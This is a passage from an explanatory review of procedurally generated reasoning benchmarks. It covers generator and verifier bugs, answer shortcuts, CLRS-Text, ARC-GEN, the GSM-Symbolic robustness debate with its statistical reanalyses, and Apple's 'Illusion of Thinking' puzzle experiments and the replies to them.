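| Writing the text | Working days between dates (Reasoning Gym) | If the period runs into the next year, the text still gives the old year for the end date |
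| Rejecting bad instances | Angles of a convex polygon (Reasoning Gym) | The missing angle can exceed 180°, which no convex polygon allows |
| Checking the reply | Whether a simulation comes to a halt (Reasoning Gym) | Any reply that isn't empty gets full marks |

Construction fails badly in the Futoshiki generator. The program starts with a correct grid, and reading the signs off that grid would guarantee the answer, but it chooses the signs at random instead. With the default four signs, all of them agree with the grid in only (1/2)⁴ of cases, or about 6%. The last defect in the table occurs because Python treats any non-empty piece of text as true, including the word "False".

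Sileo and colleagues built a competing collection and did not blind their audit, so their counts are a poor basis for ranking the libraries. But anyone can check the individual bugs in the public code. These bugs matter more than isolated errors in a fixed benchmark because a bug in a generator can affect everything it produces, and testing on more instances won't average it out. Fixing the code, however, corrects all future instances.

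Verifiers can also be too strict. Sileo and colleagues found that Reasoning Gym's verifier for Survo puzzles accepts only the solution that the generator sampled, even when the puzzle has others. Their own collection accepts any valid answer in testing. For training, it stores a single standard answer to each problem, because arbitrary choices between equally good answers would add noise to the training signal.

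### What to reject and what to balance

A generator should check that an instance has a solution before writing it as text. Srivastava and colleagues skip any problem that has none. Other generators keep unsolvable instances and make "no solution" a possible answer, as Reasoning Gym does with blocked grids. If the verifier accepts only one answer, the generator must also check that there is only one. The shortest cooking time is always unique, but a question about which steps determine it may have more than one answer. If B takes exactly as long as A and C together, both chains determine the time. This happens in 1,770 of the 216,000 instances with times from 1 to 60 minutes. The designer can discard these instances, accept both answers or state a rule for ties.

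An instance can have a unique answer and still be useless, so some generators run further checks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a generator that builds random logical premises and a conclusion to prove from them. It requires all the formulas to be different, uses a solver to confirm that the premises imply the conclusion, and treats two problems as duplicates if they differ only in the names of their variables. The same rule for duplicates makes sense for recipes, since comparing the texts would miss a pair that differ only in the names of their steps. ArgGYM's generator also rejects any problem that doesn't contain the kind of reasoning it is meant to require.

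Finally, the answer has to fit into the model's reply. A solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Srivastava and colleagues allow about 12 tokens for each move. A solution for eight discs therefore needs about 3,060 tokens, not counting any reasoning. If the estimate exceeds 85% of a model's token limit, their program reduces the size of the problem by a fifth and tries again.

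Rejection filters instances one at a time, so the answers across a set of valid instances can still be unevenly distributed. In the cook's problem, with times from 1 to 60 minutes, 5,251 instances have the answer 60, 60 have the answer 120, and two have the answer 2. This hardly matters for the score, since a model that always answered 60 would be right 2.4% of the time. Uneven answers matter much more when there are few possible answers. In MathConstraint, 30.7% of the problems are unsolvable, and Pati and colleagues did not adjust this share after sampling. A model that called every problem unsolvable would therefore score 30.7%. Three of the twelve models they tested without tools did worse, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 18.5%. A score of 35% on this test means little unless the report also gives separate results for solvable and unsolvable problems.

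Balancing the answers may not remove every shortcut. Always adding A and C scores 84% because together they usually take longer than B. We could prevent this by discarding ties, keeping every instance in which B takes longer and keeping only 19% of the others. The two cases would then be equally common, so always adding A and C would score 50%. But a model could still use the length of B alone to choose its answer. If it answered B whenever B took at least 36 minutes and added A and C otherwise, it would score about 73%.

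Number ranges and text length can also give away answers. A recipe with more steps takes longer to describe and usually longer to cook, so the length of the text alone is a clue to the answer. Wide ranges can also change what a test measures, since large numbers add difficult arithmetic to a planning problem. For this reason, the algebra generator in *The Dichotomy* draws solutions from −12 to 12 for linear equations but only from −5 to 5 for cubic ones, whose coefficients would otherwise become very large. Sileo and colleagues recommend checking for leaks by trying to predict the answers from the most common label, the words, the length or the formatting alone. If this works much better than chance, the generator needs to change.

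### CLRS-Text: one pipeline for thirty algorithms

CLRS-Text is based on an earlier benchmark for neural networks that operate directly on graphs. For that benchmark, described in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) listed 94 algorithms and data structures from the standard textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, known as CLRS after its authors' initials. They kept 30 algorithms, which cover sorting, searching, graphs, text matching and geometry, among other areas.

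Most of the exclusions were about getting and checking answers. The benchmark leaves out NP-hard problems, a large class for which nobody knows an efficient exact method, so that answers for large inputs are reliable. It also leaves out tasks with numerical answers, since scores would depend on how a network represents numbers. The cook's question would have been excluded for this reason, but it could have qualified by asking for the steps in the longest chain, much as the benchmark asks for the connections on a shortest path rather than the path's length. Merge sort and some other well-known algorithms were excluded because they need extra memory, and it was unclear how to represent it.

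For each instance, the program runs the textbook algorithm on a random input and records the input, the output and the states in between. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts these records into text for language models. For insertion sort, the model might receive the list [5 2 4 3 1]. It has to write the list after each insertion, starting with [2 5 4 3 1] and [2 4 5 3 1], and then the sorted list [1 2 3 4 5].

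The full record of an algorithm's state would often be too long. A graph with 64 nodes has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible connections, and an algorithm may update information about all of them at every step. Gemma 2B, the small model used in the main experiments, could read only 8,192 tokens. CLRS-Text therefore prints only the history of the variable that eventually becomes the answer. This variable sometimes stays the same for several steps because only the unprinted parts of the state are changing.

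The test consists of new instances, with five sets of 125 for each algorithm and problem size. A program takes the last list in the model's reply and compares it with the stored answer, character by character. This strict comparison can work because, in the original benchmark, an algorithm that could choose freely between nodes always takes the one that comes first in the input. A model trained on the tasks can learn this convention, but one that sees only two examples, as Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did, may give a different, equally valid answer and get no credit.

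A common pipeline makes it easy to add tasks and compare results, but a weakness in the pipeline can affect many tasks. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) criticised the original benchmark for sampling its graphs in only one way, usually by connecting each pair of nodes with probability 0.5. In a graph of 64 nodes, almost every node then has between 20 and 43 neighbours, so a method that fails on sparse or uneven graphs could still score well. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) addressed this with sparser graphs and two further graph types, and *GraphBench* (2025), a later collection of graph tasks, uses six types.

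### ARC-GEN: imitating an existing benchmark

CLRS-Text could use any inputs that suited its algorithms, but *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) was designed to copy an existing test written by hand, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). ARC is a set of visual puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The public training set has 400 puzzles, most with three to five pairs. Moffitt wrote a separate generator for each puzzle.

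In one puzzle, the input has three pink rectangles on a light blue background, some of them with holes. The output adds a green border around each rectangle and fills the holes with yellow. The generator first picks the sizes and positions of the rectangles at random, and starts again if two of them overlap or come too close. It then picks the holes, and starts again if they cover fewer than six cells in total. Finally, it paints the input and output grids at the same time. The program never has to solve the puzzle, because it constructs the output from the rectangles and holes it has already placed.

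The main risk in copying a puzzle is making the copy too narrow. A generator that only draws rectangles without holes would have been easier to write, but a program could then pass every generated example without being able to handle holes. To guard against this, Moffitt worked out by hand the settings that reproduce the original examples. Each generator includes a function that rebuilds those examples exactly, and the function works for all 400 puzzles.

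Moffitt also tested the generated examples on two existing sets of solution programs, one from RE-ARC that covers all 400 puzzles and one from BARC that covers 108. Both sets solved every puzzle they covered on ARC-GEN's examples, but the BARC programs solved only 4 of the 108 on examples from RE-ARC's generator. That generator is designed to vary the puzzles more, for instance by changing the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid, and a program written for the original puzzle may not handle those changes. The wider variety is useful for testing whether a solver has learned a more general rule, while ARC-GEN is better for checking solutions to the original puzzles.

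These tests show that ARC-GEN can produce the original examples and that its rules agree with other people's reading of the puzzles. They are weaker evidence that its random examples generally resemble the originals. Moffitt supplied the settings for the originals by hand, so the random sampler might produce similar grids only rarely. A handful of examples per puzzle is also too few to show what a typical example looks like.

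ARC-GEN's first large use was in the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, in which people competed to write the shortest program for each puzzle. If programs had only needed to pass the original examples, contestants could have stored the correct output grids in compressed form without implementing the puzzle's rule. The organisers therefore tested each program on hundreds of generated examples, 100,000 across all the puzzles. Storing that many grids would make a program much too long to win.

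## Do scores hold when only names and numbers change?

The strongest models' scores mostly hold when only names and numbers change. Changing them in school mathematics problems had almost no effect on GPT-4o's scores in 2024, and small tests of newer models suggest the same. Many smaller models lost a few points, but chance and harder arithmetic explain part of the drop. Most of the evidence comes from one widely discussed study and from researchers who rechecked it.

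### Fifty versions of a hundred problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, into templates. In one template, a cook peels a certain number of shrimps a minute and sautés them in batches, and the question is how long the whole job takes. The template lists the values allowed in each slot, so the answer can vary while the steps stay the same. It also requires the total to divide evenly so that the answer is a whole number. If the cook peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 at a time in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes.

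Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 problems from each template, making 50 tests of 100 problems each, and gave the tests to 25 models. Four came from OpenAI, and the other 21 were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt began with eight solved examples.

A model's score varied from test to test, although the steps needed for each problem stayed the same. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best test than on its worst, and the gap for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. Most models also had a lower average score on these tests than on the 100 original problems. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing only the numbers.

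Three of the study's four other versions change the number of clauses in each problem. GSM-M1 removes one, GSM-P1 adds one and GSM-P2 adds two. For example, in one problem a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The P1 version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The P2 version also takes 25% off any bill above $10, so the answer is $18.

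GSM-NoOp adds a statement to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, in per cent:

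| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One clause fewer (M1) | One clause more (P1) | Two clauses more (P2) | Irrelevant statement (NoOp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 53.0 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.6 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

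Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models do not reason formally. They suspect that models instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". In their view, someone who understands a school problem would still solve it if the values changed. They also point out that accuracy fell faster and faster as the problems gained clauses. Their most striking evidence came from the irrelevant statements. Some models did no better on these problems even when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement, though a few weaker models improved a lot.

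Two rows of the table fit this conclusion poorly. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview did about as well with two extra clauses as with none. The claim about language models in general therefore rests mostly on the results with irrelevant statements added, since only that change greatly lowered every model's score.

### What chance alone would produce

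In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) reanalysed the published scores and argued that the spread between tests is unsurprising. Suppose a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, which was Gemma2-9B's average. Its scores on tests of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a smaller gap. Chance also explains why scores became more variable as the problems gained clauses, because the variance of a score, p(1 − p)/100, grows as the success rate p falls towards one half.

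The drop in the average is harder to judge. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the variants. The original score comes from just 100 problems and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 5.9-point gap is less than two standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared the 50 variant scores with it. The average of those 50 scores has a standard error of only about half a point, which makes the gap look far more significant. Even the 3-point figure may be too low, because *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, argues that the usual error formulas understate the uncertainty of small tests.

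When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. They also tested for a general drop using one model from each of seven groups, so that related models would not count twice, and found weak evidence for one (p = 0.047 with the largest model from each group and 0.078 with the smallest). The drop on problems with irrelevant statements, however, was significant for every model.

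In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop from new names and numbers is not significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner would solve either every renamed version of a school problem or none of them, rather than have a 79% chance of solving each one, and Gemma2-9B did not behave this way.

That is a reasonable description of an ideal solver. A model that makes occasional mistakes on both the originals and the variants falls short of that ideal, but its score drops only if it makes mistakes more often on the variants.

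### Fifty variants are not fifty problems

Ivanova and colleagues had only average scores, so they couldn't compare each variant with its own original. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and analysed the answers problem by problem.

This analysis has to allow for how similar the variants of one problem are. If a model doesn't know that "half as many again" means one and a half times as many, it will probably fail most variants of a problem that uses the phrase. Those failures share one cause, so they shouldn't be counted as 50 separate pieces of evidence. A rough calculation from Phi-2's scores suggests that the 5,000 variants carry about as much information about school problems in general as 200 unrelated problems would. Adding more variants of the same 100 problems would add little information.

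Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects logistic model, which they fitted separately for each language model:

log[P(correct) / P(wrong)] = β₀ + β₁ · Variant + uₜ, with uₜ ~ N(0, σ²)

In statisticians' shorthand, this is Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id). The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, so β₁ measures the effect of the new names and numbers. The random intercept uₜ is the same for every problem from template t. It is high for templates that are easy for the model and low for those that are hard. To see how uncertain β₁ was, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each original problem together with its variants. They refitted the equation and repeated the procedure 2,000 times.

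All but one of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average score fell by 5.3 points. Only eight of the drops were statistically significant. Because 20 separate tests can easily produce a false positive, Długosz and colleagues also corrected for multiple tests, and only Phi-2's drop remained significant. Phi-2 fell from 60% to 39.7%, and its odds of a correct answer fell to 0.23 times their previous value. With that reduction, an 80% chance of solving an original would become about a 48% chance of solving a variant.

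The other 12 results don't show that those models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a drop of a few points is hard to detect, and even the 7.1-point drop for the chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was not statistically significant. Scores fell in 19 of 20 cases, which suggests that the variants were a little harder for models like these. But the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because every model was tested on the same problems and many of the models are closely related.

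The rerun also casts doubt on two of the four significant results that Ivanova and colleagues found. In the original table, the base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma-7B both average 25.6% on the variants, and the two versions of Llama 3 8B both average 74.6%. Długosz and colleagues measured 47.7% for the base Gemma-7B and 47.4% for the base Llama 3 8B. With these new figures, Gemma-7B's large drop almost disappears, and Llama 3 8B's apparent improvement becomes a drop. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the published models may have changed since 2024, but for these two models a copying error in the original table seems more likely.

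### Larger numbers in the variants

If the variants were slightly harder, it may be because their larger numbers made the arithmetic harder. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that one published template could not produce the problem it came from. The original has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, while the template allows only 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls.

They measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate the effect on this template. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original's, and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For the chat-tuned Llama 3 8B, the same change would lower accuracy by only 0.8 points. This is one template out of 100, so it shows that number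 size could matter but not how much it did.

Mirzadeh and colleagues said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. But Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in both sets of problems and found that those in the variants tended to be larger. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. At the size where the gap is widest, the share of numbers up to that size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals.

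They then added the size of the numbers to their equation:

log[P(correct) / P(wrong)] = β₀ + β₁ · Variant + β₂ · γ + uₜ, with γ = Σ log₁₀ n

Here γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem, a rough measure of how many digits the model has to handle. (Długosz and colleagues subtract the average of γ before fitting, which doesn't affect β₁.) For the cook's times of 10, 20 and 15 minutes, γ is 1 + 1.30 + 1.18, or about 3.5. With this term included, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant, but all eight estimates were still drops, so larger numbers may explain only part of the decline.

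Phi-2's 20-point loss is the clearest case of a drop caused by arithmetic errors. Długosz and colleagues also asked models to write a short Python function, so that the computer did the calculation. Phi-2 then scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, which shows that it could still work out which operations the new problems needed.

Two other models, Gemma2-9B and the mathematics-specialised Mathstral, showed a statistically significant drop only with the original prompt, and number size explained little of it. Długosz and colleagues infer that these two relied on patterns from their training data. This inference is tentative, because Gemma2-9B also lost 5.5 points with one of the reworded prompts, although that drop was not statistically significant.

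The re-evaluation covers only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, all from the original study's list, so it can't show how newer or larger models behave. It also leaves out the versions with added clauses and irrelevant statements, where scores fell the most.

Arithmetic errors cannot account for the drop in accuracy when clauses are added. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in the answers of the chat-tuned Gemma2-9B and found that 97.1% were correct on problems with two extra clauses. At that rate, about 84% of the answers would contain no arithmetic errors even if each problem took six calculations, but the model scored 41.8%.

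### Searching for the worst variants

A random sample of variants can make a model look more reliable than it is. In the cooking problem, a solver that always adds A and C gets 84% of random instances right but fails every time B takes longest. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for such failures using logic-preserving difficulty scaling, which selects, from the values a template allows, those that a particular model struggles with.

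The method needs a way to measure difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues first collect a model's answers to 200 variants of a template that it solved correctly. For each answer, they average the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it writes. They then do the same for a new variant, which gives a vector h, and measure how unusual it is:

D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the vectors from the correct answers and Σ is their covariance matrix. A deviation counts for more in directions where the correct answers vary little. On GSM-Symbolic templates, if we pick one variant that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong and one it got right, the one it got wrong has the larger D about 80% of the time.

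The search starts from one variant and changes one slot at a time. A measure that takes less compute than D and uses only the problem text narrows the candidates, and the search keeps the 16 variants with the highest D. For at least half of the templates, Llama 3.1 8B failed every variant kept after six rounds.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared accuracy on all the variants the search had explored with accuracy on an equal number of random variants. Relative to the original problems, Qwen2.5 72B lost 2.2% on the random variants and 9.0% on the searched ones, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 9.7% and 17.6%. Llama 3.1 70B lost the least, with a drop of only 2.3% even on the searched variants. Mondorf and colleagues then sorted the variants into 20 groups by difficulty. Even Llama 3.1 70B solved only 42% of the hardest group, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 11%.

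These figures show that a model can score well on average and still have clusters of failures, but they don't measure how often users would encounter those failures. The search selects variants using the model's own answers, so it partly selects mistakes the model has just made. Not every failure reflects poor reasoning, either. In the examples that Mondorf and colleagues examined, variants of medium difficulty usually led to small arithmetic errors, while the hardest ones often led to answers that were badly wrong.

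The experiments cover Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4, so they don't show how many such failures a current frontier model has. Outsiders can't read the internal activations of commercial models, but they might be able to predict errors by comparing the wording of an answer with that of correct answers. This method predicted Llama 3.1 8B's errors almost as well as activations did, at 78%.

### Are the irrelevant statements really irrelevant?

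The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large to be chance, but some of them may come from the added statements themselves. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where Mirzadeh and most of the co-authors worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the test used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an extra statement for each of 1,000 problems, and 945 were usable. Scores fell by nearly as much as in the original study.

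GPT-5.5 then judged whether each statement was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. It accepted a bulk discount for buying at least 50 items in a problem about a smaller purchase, but rejected a remark that three of a player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total. On the 117 remaining problems, the models lost 0 to 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

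The choice of statements, rather than progress in models, can explain why the drop disappeared for GPT-4o, because the experiment used the version that was current when the original study came out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that models make a reasonable guess when they act on an unclear remark, since people seldom mention a detail for no reason.

This probably explains part of the original effect, but some of the published mistakes are hard to excuse. One was leaving small kiwis out of a count of kiwis. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies for $291, and there is an added remark that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took the 10% off and answered $261.90, although the question was what Liam should pay now.

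The filter may also have made the test too easy, because a language model that judges relevance may remove some of the statements that language models misread. For example, it excluded the remark "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful reader would probably ignore. However, a second check by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Without Apple's problems, outsiders cannot work out how many of the original errors were reasonable guesses.

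### Newer models and harder mathematics

More recent frontier models show no sign of a large drop in scores from new names alone, though the tests are small. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark in which models write logical formulas to define a concept, includes a 30-problem trial that replaced every symbol with a made-up word, so that P became "Foo" and R became "Blorp". Gemini 3's score fell from 40.0% to 33.3% and GPT-5.2's rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a net change of two problems in each case. These results rule out a collapse in scores, but the trial could have missed a modest effect.

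Scores can fall further on competition problems than on school arithmetic. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Frontier models were largely resilient to the changes, while open models failed in various ways.

Other researchers have built "functional" versions of hard tests, in which a program generates new versions of the problems. Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues did this for MATH in 2024, as did Gulati and colleagues for the Putnam, a university competition, in *Putnam-AXIOM* (2024). Such variants can clearly expose memorisation, as changing the numbers did for the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on the MATH test.

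For a model without such obvious contamination, a drop on harder problems is more difficult to interpret, because new numbers can change the method needed to solve a problem. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 factorises into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, but x² − 5x + 7 = 0 has no real solutions. Unless the generator keeps the method fixed, the score may fall only because the new problems are harder.

*GSM-SEM* (2026) deliberately changes both the meaning and the surface of GSM8K problems. In its opening examples, which include answers from GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B, models fail more often on these rewrites than on GSM-Symbolic's. The examples suggest that a model can handle every change of name and number in a template and still fail when the situation changes. However, a few selected examples can't show how common such failures are, and a problem with a new meaning may need new steps.

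## What happens as the tasks get harder?

Accuracy usually falls, and it can drop from nearly perfect to nearly zero over a small range of problem sizes. Researchers measure this by generating tasks at several difficulty settings and plotting the model's accuracy at each one. The curve shows where the model starts to fail and how quickly its accuracy drops, which can't be seen from an average over all the settings.

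Accuracy can fall as problems grow for several reasons, which the curve alone can't distinguish. As with longer cooking problems, a model may lack a method that works at that size, or make a mistake while using the right one. The answer may also exceed the model's output limit, and some problems change in kind as they grow or become unsolvable. A 2025 dispute over a paper from Apple was largely about which of these causes explained the failures. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they failed don't show where current models would fail.

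### How small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of N discs of different sizes on the first peg. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that a list of n moves contains no mistake is

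P(all correct) = pⁿ.

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves only about 36% of ten-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles. At 99.99% per move, it solves about 90%.

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | about 0% | 4% |

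In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model is equally reliable on every move, each extra disc therefore roughly squares its chance of success, and its score drops sharply as discs are added even though its accuracy per move stays the same. The average score then depends mostly on which sizes the designers chose. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would average 92% on a test with three to eight discs and 18% on a test with nine to fourteen.

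The formula also gives the length at which half of all attempts succeed, which is about 0.69/(1 − p) moves. That is 69 moves at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single moves would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the model could complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slow for this reason.

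Real errors are not fully independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but writing out reasoning before answering reduced it. Models can also correct their mistakes. The formula is therefore best used as a baseline.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers were at Apple, and some of them had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without this working, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Some experiments also included OpenAI's o3-mini. There were four puzzles, each with a size N:

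| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs to another peg | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in proportion to N |
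| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in proportion to N |

A simulator checked every move. Any legal route to the goal counted as correct, but one illegal move made the attempt a failure. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, models without the extra working did about as well as reasoning models, or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. The reasoning models' working grew longer with puzzle size at first, then shrank as accuracy approached zero, although the models were mostly well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this shrinking as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models use extra computation.

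They then put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy collapsed at roughly the same sizes as before. They concluded that models struggle both to find logical steps and to carry them out. This is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi. Its algorithm is in many textbooks, so the models probably already knew it and failed when applying it.

The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker. Shojaee and colleagues added this puzzle because its solution is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied is a search that tries each possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution.

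With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with twelve discs it went wrong before move 50. If every move had the same chance of error, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both puzzles. The shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the complete solution for ten, so the model was making mistakes in moves it often got right with ten. Chance may explain part of the difference, since there were at most 25 attempts at each size, but a fixed error rate still fits these results poorly.

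### Which objections hold up?

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Its first objection was that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for twelve discs takes about 41,000 tokens, but one for thirteen takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than twelve discs.

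However, the models started to fail at seven to nine discs, where a solution takes only about 1,300 to 5,100 tokens. Lawsen's comment originally put the limit at six or seven discs, on the assumption that models write out the complete list of moves again at every step, but readers pointed out that they don't. In the corrected version, Lawsen argues instead that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain unfinished lists, but not illegal moves in the first tenth of a solution.

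The second objection is correct, because River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The original experiments included these puzzles and marked every attempt as a failure, so a correct answer of "impossible" would have scored zero. A routine solvability check would have caught this. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles too, and point out that accuracy had already collapsed for most of the models they tested at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

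Lawsen also objected to measuring difficulty by solution length. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule gives each one, whereas River Crossing requires the solver to search for a short solution. It is therefore not contradictory that Claude could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but typically went wrong by the fourth move in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the search for an 11-move crossing is small, and suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. They now use puzzle size mainly to compare results within one type of puzzle.

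Blocks World had a similar problem. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any correct sequence. Finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding a nearly shortest one, so some models may have worked on a harder problem than the simulator required. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the minimum.

As an alternative test, Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate a precise success rate. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, perhaps from memory, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves.

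Other critics blamed the randomness in how models choose tokens, since a longer solution gives more chances for an unlucky choice. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to 0, so it always picked the most probable token. It then failed at eight discs, where it had previously succeeded in 18% of attempts. They concluded that randomness was not the main cause.

This test is weaker than it looks because each size of puzzle has only one starting position, so 25 attempts at temperature 0 are essentially the same attempt repeated. A model that always picks the most probable token can also still make mistakes, and those mistakes can compound. In Blocks World, setting the temperature to 0 made R1 fail with four blocks, whereas with random sampling it solved 44% of attempts at that size and did not collapse until 30 blocks.

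Lawsen's comment spread widely as a serious rebuttal. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen then explained that it was a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen called it "obvious satire" and regretted that people couldn't tell it apart from real research. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this to dismiss the comment altogether. But the comment's point about unsolvable puzzles is mathematical, so whether it is right doesn't depend on Lawsen's intention.

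### Repeating the experiment

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, each request covered only a few moves and started from the position the model had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed with about eight discs or more. It also wrote less per request on puzzles beyond its ability, so long answers probably don't fully explain why the amount of working shrank in Apple's experiments.

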